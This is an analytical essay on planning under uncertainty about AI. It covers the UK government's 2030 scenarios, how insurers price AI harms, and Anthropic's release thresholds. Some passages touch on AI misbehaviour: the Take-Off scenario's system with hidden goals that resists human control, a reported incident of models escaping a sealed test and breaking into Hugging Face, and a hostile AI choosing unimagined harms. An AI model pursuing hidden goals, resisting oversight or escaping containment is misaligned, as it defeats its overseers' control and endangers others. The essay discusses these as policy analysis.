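In 2026 the Government Office for Science kept the five uncertainties almost unchanged and added a sixth, the effect on jobs, which it had previously combined with how widely people use AI. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. A 1 is the lowest outcome the office considers plausible for 2030 and a 5 is the highest, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in 2026.

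| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The futures follow three trajectories for AI capability. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues, and by 2030 AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work from 2029, and the most advanced system has acquired hidden goals in training that cause it to resist human control.

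The office says that estimating the likelihood of each future is outside the scope of the work. It explains, much as Knight did, that under deep uncertainty even the range of possibilities is unknown, and that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve the uncertainty.

Because the scenarios leave out UK policy, officials can test policies against them. If a scenario already included a generous retraining scheme, officials could not use it to see what such a scheme would change. Leaving out UK policy also helps meet Helgeson's requirement that the states in a decision table should not depend on the option chosen, though it works better for some policies than for others. Training courses in Britain will hardly affect how capable AI becomes, but a British law on publishing model weights could change who has access to AI, which is fixed in each scenario.

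To test a policy, officials ask four questions about it for each future. What would make the policy easier or harder to deliver? Would people in 2030 call it a success? Who would gain and who would lose? What would the department have to start, stop or change now for it to work?

### A retraining scheme in five futures

Suppose a department wants to pay for a year's retraining for office workers who lose their jobs to AI, mainly to supervise and audit AI systems. In the table below, the middle column summarises what the Government Office for Science expects to happen to displaced workers in each scenario, and the last column gives the likely result of this invented scheme.

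| | Displaced workers | The scheme |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | Mostly junior staff in a few sectors; many take large pay cuts in new careers | Helps a small number of people, and many places go unused |
| **Open Frontier** | Large layoffs in technology, finance and professional services; most people find work, often for less pay | Many applicants, but few well-paid AI jobs to train them for |
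| **Augmented Growth** | Many new jobs integrating and supervising AI; unemployment stays stable | Succeeds |
| **Transformation Economy** | Unemployment at recession levels; only half find another job | Trains people for work that companies are automating |
| **Take-Off** | Unemployment above recession levels; most people can add little through mental work | Fails |

The new jobs in Transformation Economy involve manual skill, physical presence or human contact, so the department could add courses in care work and construction. But the courses would not create vacancies, so when only half of displaced workers find another job, those who retrain may take jobs that other displaced workers would have had. Many displaced workers would need income support instead, which the government would have to fund while its revenue from taxes on wages was falling.

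The department might therefore start with a small scheme, include courses for in-person jobs, and prepare to move money into income support. It could start moving the money if fewer than, say, 60% of people find suitable work within six months of finishing a course. Tests of AI models would be a poor trigger, because Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but differ in whether employers still want people.

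Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, ran a similar exercise in July 2026. According to its paper *Planning for More Than One Future*, 46 people from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations tested policies against a slow and a fast version of 2030. Participants discussing the United States generally wanted more training in both versions. Those discussing the rest of the world more often thought training suited the slow version, and leaned towards public investment and social protection in the fast one.

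Some groups proposed triggers that would expand unemployment insurance automatically. Others objected that governments had historically created such measures only after a crisis forced them to. Many participants doubted that the policies they had discussed would be enough in the fast future. This was probably the most useful thing they learned, since people can easily mistake a list of popular policies for a plan if nobody asks what adopting them all would achieve.

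### How the first set compares with events

The 2023 scenarios include "key turning points in 2025" for each future, so people can now check them.

Some of the scenarios came close to what happened. In one, companies from authoritarian states began selling capable AI products worldwide at competitive prices. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and China has since led in open-weight models. In another scenario, a technical breakthrough eased fears that AI progress was reaching its limits. Something similar happened, but it came from training models to reason before they answer, not from the new architecture GO-Science had imagined.

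Other turning points were badly wrong. In the AI Disappoints scenario, investors abandoned AI in 2025, causing a brief financial crisis. Outside funding for AI companies actually grew by more than 200% that year. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a shortage of data centres pushed developers towards narrow, specialised systems. In fact, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and the leading developers built general-purpose agents.

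The scenarios deserve only modest credit for their successes, because a set containing both a boom and a bust is bound to get something right. The more important failure was that AI capabilities passed the most cautious scenario, AI Disappoints, four years before 2030. In that scenario, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with complex multi-step tasks and usually need close supervision. By February 2026, the best model could complete, at least half the time, software tasks that take a person 12 hours.

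The Government Office for Science replaced it with Slow Burn, in which AI writes nearly all code. It made several other large changes:

- Open Frontier, the successor to a future called AI "Wild West", has a capability score of 1 instead of 3.
- Transformation Economy, the successor to AI Disrupts the Workforce, has an adoption score of 5 instead of 3, because many companies would have to adopt AI before it could displace so many workers.
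- Take-Off combines two earlier futures. The one it mainly follows scored 4 for safety, and Take-Off scores 1.
- Augmented Growth is new, and gives a more balanced picture of risks and benefits.

The new range may be too low as well. In both slow futures progress continues until 2028, and in 2030 AI can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR's measurements from November 2026 suggest that the best model can already complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that horizon doubled every four months until the end of 2028, it would reach:

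40 hours × 2^(25 ÷ 4) ≈ 3,000 hours

That is about 18 months of full-time work. Requiring the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% might cut this to a fifth, which is still more than three months. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and the office warns against relying on any single benchmark. Even so, it seems that progress would have to falter almost immediately, rather than after 2028, for the slow futures to happen.

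This history casts doubt on the claim that more data cannot resolve uncertainty. The office rewrote its entire evidence base for the 2026 edition and concluded from the new evidence that AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". The data narrowed the range of futures, although defenders of the claim could fairly reply that it didn't show which one will happen. If evidence can remove a future altogether, it can also make one less likely, so officials who use the scenarios would benefit from knowing which of the five have become less likely since June.

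### The health department's choice

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used the scenarios and regularly ask for them. It describes only one use in detail, by the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to test its strategies.

That department kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. It reasoned that the important question for the health service was how Britain would use and govern advanced AI, rather than whether advanced AI would exist. It extended the three scenarios further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about whether the scenarios were credible. The office does not name any plan that the department changed because of this work. The exercise is evidence that officials find the scenarios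 usable, but it does not show that the scenarios improve decisions.

Dropping the slow futures is reasonable if the aim is to find out what rapid progress would disrupt, but it would be a mistake if the department were deciding how many radiologists to train. A plan to train fewer because AI will read the scans could look sensible in all three remaining futures and still fail in Slow Burn, where public opposition and legal liability hold back the use of AI.

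### Do the futures need probabilities?

Officials who have no probabilities may supply their own, and the obvious way is to treat the five futures as equally likely. Two of them, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, have severe job losses, so the chance of severe losses would be 40%. But someone could equally well give each of the three trajectories a third, then divide it among the futures on that trajectory:

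⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × 1 = 50%

This again applies the principle of insufficient reason, with its usual fault. Counting futures also makes a slowdown seem twice as likely in the second edition as in the first, even though AI progressed rapidly between them, because one of the five futures had a capability score of 1 in the first edition and two have it in the second.

As in the release decision, the difference matters only if the threshold for acting lies between the two figures. If an emergency income scheme cost £2.25 billion to prepare and saved £5 billion when job losses were severe, the threshold would be 45%, so the decision would depend on how the official counted.

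People may also give too much weight to whichever story is easiest to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave a higher probability on average, even though a suspension together with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension alone. Philip Tetlock also found, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), that after experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to well over 100%.

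The same thing may have happened in the public workshops that GO-Science commissioned for its first edition. The 32 participants found the risks of AI easier to imagine than the benefits, though the scenarios were deliberately gloomy. They also judged for themselves how likely the scenarios were, and some called the future with mass job losses inevitable. At the Washington workshop, the professionals disagreed about how likely the slow and fast futures were, although Partnership on AI had presented neither as a prediction.

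Defenders of the method have several good replies. A department that saw a 45% next to one future might plan for that one and neglect the rest. The futures also overlap, since the Government Office for Science expects the real 2030 to mix elements of all five or to move from one to another, and probabilities that add up to 100% require outcomes that can't happen together. And the probability that a story as detailed as Take-Off will happen exactly as written is close to zero, so stating it would not help a planner.

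Scenarios also have some experimental support. Paul Schoemaker, who studied decision making and had worked on scenarios at the oil company Shell, reported in 1993 that they could widen the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities. People usually make these ranges too narrow. He suggested that scenarios use the pull of a good story, itself a bias, to counteract overconfidence. This is consistent with Tetlock's result, since an exercise that makes neglected outcomes feel more likely will help overconfident people and mislead others. But like the tests of RDM, these experiments measured what people thought, so they can't show that organisations using scenarios make better decisions years later.

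The replies are persuasive about the five stories but less so about the three trajectories. By 2030 AI progress will have slowed, continued or accelerated, and careful definitions would make these outcomes mutually exclusive. The office could publish a rough probability range for each trajectory without assigning probabilities to the stories. It already makes such judgements in words. For example, it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, which counts against Open Frontier, the story in which many companies and countries compete.

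### The OECD's trajectories and the missing futures

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, offers four main scenarios as a baseline for studying the effects of AI. In these, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper describes AI's abilities using the OECD's own capability indicators. Because the four scenarios differ only in the pace of progress, it would be easier to attach probabilities to them than to the UK government's. But a department planning for unemployment would have to work out the effects on jobs itself, and those effects can be very different at the same level of capability, as they are in the UK's Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios.

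The OECD's set includes a scenario in which AI progress stalls, while AI improves substantially after 2026 in every British scenario. The two sets are otherwise similar, but this is weak evidence that either covers the right range, because some of the same people worked on both. The British office consulted Docherty for its first edition and Hobbs for its second.

Five scenarios can cover only a few of the possible futures, since six uncertainties with two extremes each give 64 combinations, without counting intermediate values. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that adoption of very capable AI could be low because of laws, costs or habits, but none of its five scenarios describes this. None combines its highest level of capability with secure AI either, although the 2023 set included that combination. A department planning how to share the wealth from extremely capable AI under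 reliable human control would have no scenario in which to test its ideas.

The office hopes the scenarios will become a shared baseline across government. This would help departments plan consistently, but it would also lead them all to overlook the same possibilities. The office encourages departments to write their own narratives, so a department that thought of a missing future could add it.

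## Insuring AI harms that have no loss record

A government can test its plans against several futures without estimating how likely each one is, but an insurer can't avoid that estimate so easily, because its customers want to know the price of cover. Knight used insurance to separate risk from uncertainty. If people can group similar cases and count the losses, an insurer can pool them and turn each customer's unpredictable loss into a fixed yearly cost. In a passage that the research institute AIER quotes, he wrote that the uncertainty that produces profit "in its very nature cannot be insured". If he was right, the terms insurers offer should show which AI harms people can measure.

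### Frequency times severity

An insurer's basic calculation is:

expected annual loss = frequency × severity

Frequency is the number of losses a year, and severity is their average cost. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a one in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, and each fire costs $200,000. The insurer can expect ten fires and $2 million in claims a year, so it must charge each owner $200 a year plus a share of its expenses and profit. $5 million would pay for 25 fires, and the insurer will almost never have more than that in a year.

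An insurer estimates the frequency of fires by dividing the number of past fires by the number of years. This method gives a frequency of zero for anything that has not happened yet, and it cannot estimate severity because there are no losses to average.

It is more useful to ask how frequent an event could be without making the quiet record surprising. If events arrive independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of none in five years is e^(−5λ). That chance falls to 5% when:

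λ = ln(20) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.6

Five years without an event therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 0.6 a year, or one event every 20 months. If each event would cost $100 million, the expected loss could be anywhere from zero to $60 million a year. Bringing the upper limit down to one event a century would take 300 years without an event.

Insurers normally get hundreds of years of experience by adding customers. Fifty companies over five years provide 250 company-years, which lowers the upper limit on the event rate to 0.012 a year for each company. But this works only if their losses are independent. If all fifty use the same AI model and the insurer is worried about a fault in that model, the insurer learns little more from them than from one company.

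Developers also keep replacing their models. If the current model was released four years into the five-year record, only the last year covers it, and the limit rises to three events a year. The earlier years are probably still relevant, but how much weight to give them is a matter of judgement.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) considers this constant change the real difficulty. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds the usual complaint about missing data trivial, since every new risk starts without a loss record. AI is also easier to investigate than early nuclear power was, because testers can cheaply attack a live system to see how it fails, and insurers already know what an intellectual property lawsuit costs. This answers the complaint well for the severity of ordinary claims but less well for frequency, because an insurer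 that knows how often a system fails under attack must still guess how often its customers' failures will lead to claims.

Severity is also hard to estimate. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, lists losses from AI systems producing false content that range from 812 Canadian dollars, over an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The average depends almost entirely on the largest loss. Allen treats these as the same kind of failure, which is questionable because one case is about bad advice and the other about copyright, but an insurer that separates them has even fewer cases in each group.

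### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Until recently most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers were liable for AI losses they had never charged for. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers discovered in their policies about twenty years ago (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). A July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

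American insurers mostly responded with exclusions. W. R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording for most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest of these removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.

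Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. These figures somewhat overstate how much coverage insurers have withdrawn, because an insurer can get permission for an exclusion and not use it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expected insurers to adopt the exclusions soon, but thought nobody would know how widely until policies came up for renewal. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

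A broad exclusion protects an insurer from harms it hasn't thought of by ruling out a whole category, which leaves the customer to bear them. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review of the incident advised security chiefs to check how their insurance policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, damage by a company's own AI agent may not be covered. The Insurance Services Office was already drafting exclusions for AI agents.

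John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Doyle is hardly neutral, since brokers make their money from cover. But most business software now includes some AI, so insurers and policyholders could easily disagree about whether a loss arose from it.

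Other insurers began to sell AI cover openly. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI into their policies while American ones concentrate on exclusions. Beazley's cyber policies now cover lost earnings when a company has to shut down an AI system, according to Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026). Allen's survey of the market shows that terms vary widely with the kind of harm.

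| Harm | What insurers offered in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **An AI tool falls below an agreed accuracy** | Munich Re pays, having evaluated the tool itself |
| **An AI hiring tool discriminates** | Employment liability policies still pay |
| **A security breach involves AI** | Cyber policies still pay |
| **A faulty AI product injures someone** | Liability policies pay, unless the insurer has added an exclusion |
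| **A chatbot invents facts** | Specialist policies pay up to $25 million or $50 million |
| **Customers and authors sue a leading AI developer** | OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, against claims in the billions |
| **One fault hits thousands of businesses** | No insurer has a credible price |

Insurers can test for the harms near the top in advance, or have handled similar claims for decades. For those further down, they rely on limits. A $50 million limit replaces an unknown severity with a known maximum. If the premium is $1 million, the insurer breaks even at one full claim every 50 years, and it only has to believe that claims will be rarer than that. Insurance is therefore a less exact test of Knight's distinction than it first appears, since an insurer may offer a policy with a low limit only because it can afford to be wrong.

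Some insurers also set conditions. Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its AI. The AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents comes with insurance from Lloyd's of London, as Stan (2026) explains in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*. Conditions like these can reduce losses, and they help with the problem that customers know far more about their AI than insurers do.

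Developers and anyone they harm still bear the largest possible losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its copyright settlement. The company also warned investors in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

### Pricing an attack that never happened

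Insurers in the United States already estimate losses from hypothetical catastrophes. A government terrorism insurance programme gave them a scenario in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The blast scatters radioactive caesium, and a light wind carries it about ten kilometres to the north-east. Each insurer had to work out what it would owe for property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

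Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing this for AI, repeatedly and with probabilities attached. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They aim to imagine catastrophes in the third group before they happen.

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe.
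2. A separate community of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and what it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and commissions another.

In one of their stories, a terrorist with no expertise uses an AI model to produce a nerve agent, and 5,000 people on the New York subway ride in contaminated cars. The story has points where someone could have intervened. For example, the developer could have noticed the request and alerted the security services.

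The combined figure is what Carpenter and colleagues call the process-knowable risk estimate:

estimate = (observed frequency × observed severity) + (imagined frequency × imagined severity)

Suppose familiar AI failures happen twice a year and cost $5 million each, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. Underwriters also consider a kind of disaster that isn't in the loss record, which they think would happen once in 50 years and cost $2 billion. That adds $40 million a year, so an estimate based only on the record would miss four-fifths of the $50 million total.

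Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who commissions no stories but picks up a share π of the imagined risk by casual thought. Her estimate differs from the full one by:

(π − 1) × imagined frequency × imagined severity

If π is a quarter, her estimate is $20 million, which is $30 million too low. She also understates how much losses could vary from year to year. The gap is widest in the early rounds and narrows if she gets better at imagining disasters on her own.

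This result is weaker than it looks, because it measures the analyst's error against the full estimate rather than the true risk. If the underwriters are right, her estimate is $30 million too low. But if they have overestimated the disaster's frequency tenfold, the true total is $14 million, so her estimate is $6 million too high and theirs is $36 million too high.

If the observed part is accurate, adding an estimate for imagined events brings the total closer to the truth only when that estimate is less than twice the true figure for those events. That standard is hard to meet for rare catastrophes, since the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament disagreed about extinction by far more than a factor of two. Carpenter and colleagues maintain that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios, which seems too strong. A better defence is that an insurer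 may go bankrupt if it sets aside too little money, but only loses some business if it sets aside too much. Their model leaves this out because it assumes a risk-neutral decision maker.

Other assumptions also favor the result. The underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, and the model includes no such errors about frequency. An analyst who commissions no stories can never estimate an imagined event better than the people who do. The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently at a constant rate. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge much of this, and note that real attacks tend to cluster once somebody finds a method that works. They also suggest that a hostile AI system might choose harms that people had not yet imagined. Some stories might then have to stay secret, which conflicts with the step in which the agency publishes them.

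Carpenter and colleagues insist that separate teams write the stories and underwrite them, so that the underwriters can be sceptical. If a writer describes the end of the world, an underwriter who had no part in the story might give it a frequency close to zero. This works if the underwriters become more doubtful as the stories become more extreme. If they are as frightened as the writers, they could persuade a regulator to ban a technology because of an invented event, and an analyst who never commissioned the story would have done better. Carpenter and colleagues work through both cases but have no evidence about which is more common. They also want detailed stories, but added detail can make a story seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely, as Tversky and Kahneman found with forecasters.

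The Atlanta exercise gives little reassurance here. Insurers were asked to estimate the cost of the attack, which they could do from the buildings and workers they covered, but not its likelihood. To estimate its frequency, they would have had to decide which other attacks count as the same kind of event, since a bomb at that exact corner and hour has almost no chance of happening. They would also have had to check that they weren't counting the same danger in two scenarios.

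The stories may be most useful for preventing harm, which doesn't require a price. A developer that reads about the nerve agent can set up an alert for such requests without knowing whether the attack would come once in 50 years or once in 5,000. Carpenter and colleagues would keep commissioning stories as long as the expected gain from another one, in accuracy, prevention and future options, exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. But the gain in accuracy again depends on the underwriters' own numbers. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the best way to find out whether the method has any value is to try it.

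### Can anyone trust the price?

A premium for AI harms that have no loss record may reflect opinion more than measurement. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market about AI and, in a passage that Allen quotes, concluded that their answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data in most cases". Competition also biases premiums downward. If ten insurers quote for the same cover, the customer will probably take the cheapest quote, which is likely to come from the insurer that most underestimated the danger. Where there is only one seller, the premium can be too high instead.

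Cyber insurance offers a partial precedent. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of insisting on good security, and that by paying ransoms they may have helped to finance the criminals. Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on basic requirements, such as a second login step. Trout also argues that even a crude premium, based only on a company's size and how widely it deploys AI, makes risky activity more expensive. That is true, but such a premium charges a careful company as much as a careless one with the same size and deployment.

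Trout's best evidence that insurers can price risks they have rarely seen occur comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' figure was within the right order of magnitude. This counts against a strict reading of Knight, since insurers reached a usable number without a large group of similar cases. But it is a single success, and Trout picked it already knowing the outcome. Reactors also stay in service for decades, so an estimate made in the 1970s could remain relevant long enough to prove right, whereas developers replace their AI models far more often.

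The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyber. They are probably right about everyday failures, though Allen notes that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature. To help the AI market mature faster, Allen wants a national database of anonymous incident reports, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. Insurers could use it to learn how often chatbots give costly advice, but they would learn much less about faults that affect thousands of companies on the same day.

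### When everyone claims at once

Suppose that instead of 10,000 houses, the insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use the same AI model. Each still has a one in 1,000 chance of a $200,000 loss in a given year, but the only cause is a fault in the model, which hits all of them together. The expected loss is still $2 million a year and the fair premium is still $200. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $2 billion in a year with a fault, so it needs 400 times the reserves it needed for the fires. Adding customers usually makes an insurer's losses more predictable, but here it only increases the loss when the fault occurs.

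Businesses use the same model for different tasks, so a fault in it would rarely harm all of them. The danger that it would harm many is still serious enough to limit what insurers will sell. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Governments have stepped in before when private insurers faced losses like this. The United States has backed nuclear liability since 1957. Britain helped set up a terrorism insurance pool in 1993, after bombs in the City of London led reinsurers (which insure insurers) to stop covering terrorism. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Large building projects stalled because lenders required the cover, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the losses from any future catastrophic attack.

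Allen proposes a similar backstop for AI, in which insurers would pay up to a set amount across the industry and the government would pay above it. It would be harder to run than the nuclear scheme. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, so officials can easily tell when one has had an accident. A fault in an AI model might cause small losses in thousands of offices, and someone would have to certify that the losses were one event.

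A free government backstop is valuable to insurers and developers even if nobody claims on it, and it may make them less careful. Allen is therefore not quite right that a backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right and it never has to pay. The government could charge for it, but to set a fair charge it would need to know how often losses will occur, which the insurers could not estimate. Taxpayers can survive a larger loss than an insurer can, which is a good reason to involve them, but transferring the risk to them would not show how large it is.

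Trout would prefer the leading AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. They would pay premiums according to their risk and cover one another's losses. So few members could not spread the losses from a catastrophe very far, and Trout accepts that pooling works badly for such events anyway. The hope is that companies that had to pay for each other's disasters would inspect each other's safeguards. American nuclear operators already insure some of their risks through a mutual. But AI developers compete for the same customers and may be reluctant to let rivals examine how their models work.

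## Judging whether a model is safe enough to release: Anthropic's thresholds and risk reports

An insurer can refuse to cover a harm it can't price, but a company that has trained a powerful model has to decide what to do with it. The leading AI companies make these decisions under frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

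A framework like this is a set of triggers, each with a capability threshold, a test of whether the model has reached it, and a safeguard that is required if it has. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the original policy, a model that reached this threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter than the ordinary ASL-2 ones.

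The rule replaces an estimate of the probability of harm. People who disagree about how many terrorists would try to use an AI model can still agree that a model capable of helping them needs better protection. But somebody has to set the threshold, and where they set it depends on how much risk they will accept below it. The framework covers only which safeguards a release requires, whereas the company with the flaw-finding model also had to consider whether to release it at all.

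Good triggers are easy to observe. The planners at Schiphol could measure whether aircraft emissions had risen by 10%. Nobody can directly measure "significant help" to a would-be terrorist, so Anthropic has to rely on indirect tests.

### The 2025 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had not used before. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed them. The model was clearly better than its predecessor at tasks related to weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring these protections.

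The test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explain the hesitation.

| Test | Line set in advance | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning trial** | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| **First long virology task** | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| **Second long virology task** | The same | 72% |
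| **Weapons knowledge** | Beats experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| **Virology questions with images** | Matches the experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model was |

The results on the two virology tasks are worrying, those on the knowledge questions are reassuring, and the last test no longer distinguishes between models. Outside experts who questioned the model found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

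In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had only basic internet resources, scored 25% on average, and the group that also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The ratio of the two scores is about 2.5, which is below 2.8, so on a literal reading the model passed.

The margin was very thin. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8. Anthropic reports an error of plus or minus 13 percentage points for each average, and if the two errors are independent, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. No score could have reached the fivefold line, because a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's average, though Anthropic also set an alternative line based on "raw uplift".

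A more precise trial would have removed only some of the uncertainty. Anthropic calls written plans a much weaker proxy for real attacks, which also depend on practical skill, materials and persistence. It was unsure how trial results translate into real-world help, and its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

### How sure does the company have to be?

When Anthropic announced the decision, it explained that its policy required the protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic could therefore add the protections without showing that the model was dangerous, and the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted to use the weaker ones. The policy did not define "far enough" as a level of confidence, but we can work out what level would make sense.

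Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the stronger protections, and L the expected loss they would prevent if it has. The protections are worthwhile when:

p × L > C

Suppose the protections cost $20 million and would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion if the model is above the threshold. They are worth having if p, the probability that the model is above the threshold, is more than 2%, so the company should leave them off only if it is more than 98% sure that the model is below it. If the protections prevented only half the loss, the company would need to be more than 96% sure.

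A false alarm in this case would have done only modest harm. Anthropic used classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. These need some extra computing power and inevitably block some legitimate requests, though biologists at organisations Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions. If further testing showed that the model didn't need these protections, Anthropic could remove them, and it would have learned how to run them.

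A missed danger is harder to reverse. An attacker who has received a workable plan keeps it, and a company cannot recall stolen model weights. The ASL-3 decision therefore seems right even for someone who thought Claude Opus 4 was probably below the threshold.

This reasoning depends on the company giving up little by applying the protections. If nobody knows how to build the required safeguard, precaution means withholding the model, and C becomes the value of the whole release. A company that cannot rule out danger then has a strong incentive to change either its standard of proof or its rule.

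### How the framework changed

Anthropic keeps a public record of the policy's revisions.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| **October 2024** | More flexibility; six months between rounds of testing instead of three |
| **March 2025** | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; the threshold for automated AI research split in two |
| **February 2026** | Complete rewrite, with safety roadmaps and regular risk reports |
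| **April 2026** | A clearer definition of the research threshold; more oversight of outside reviews |
| **May 2026** | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic made some of the early changes because it found that its tests couldn't do what the rules required. The first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to ensure that tests gave a warning before a model became dangerous. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that it couldn't confidently predict such a margin with its techniques, and it had been relying on observation and rough predictions instead.

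The threshold for automated AI research caused similar trouble. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was sensible, because it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold if the company does what the threshold would require anyway.

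Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later. The original version used "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would not train or release a dangerous model until it had the matching safeguards. Version 3.0 separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic publishes the roadmap's goals and grades its own progress toward them, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

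Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but an uncertain result persuaded few people.

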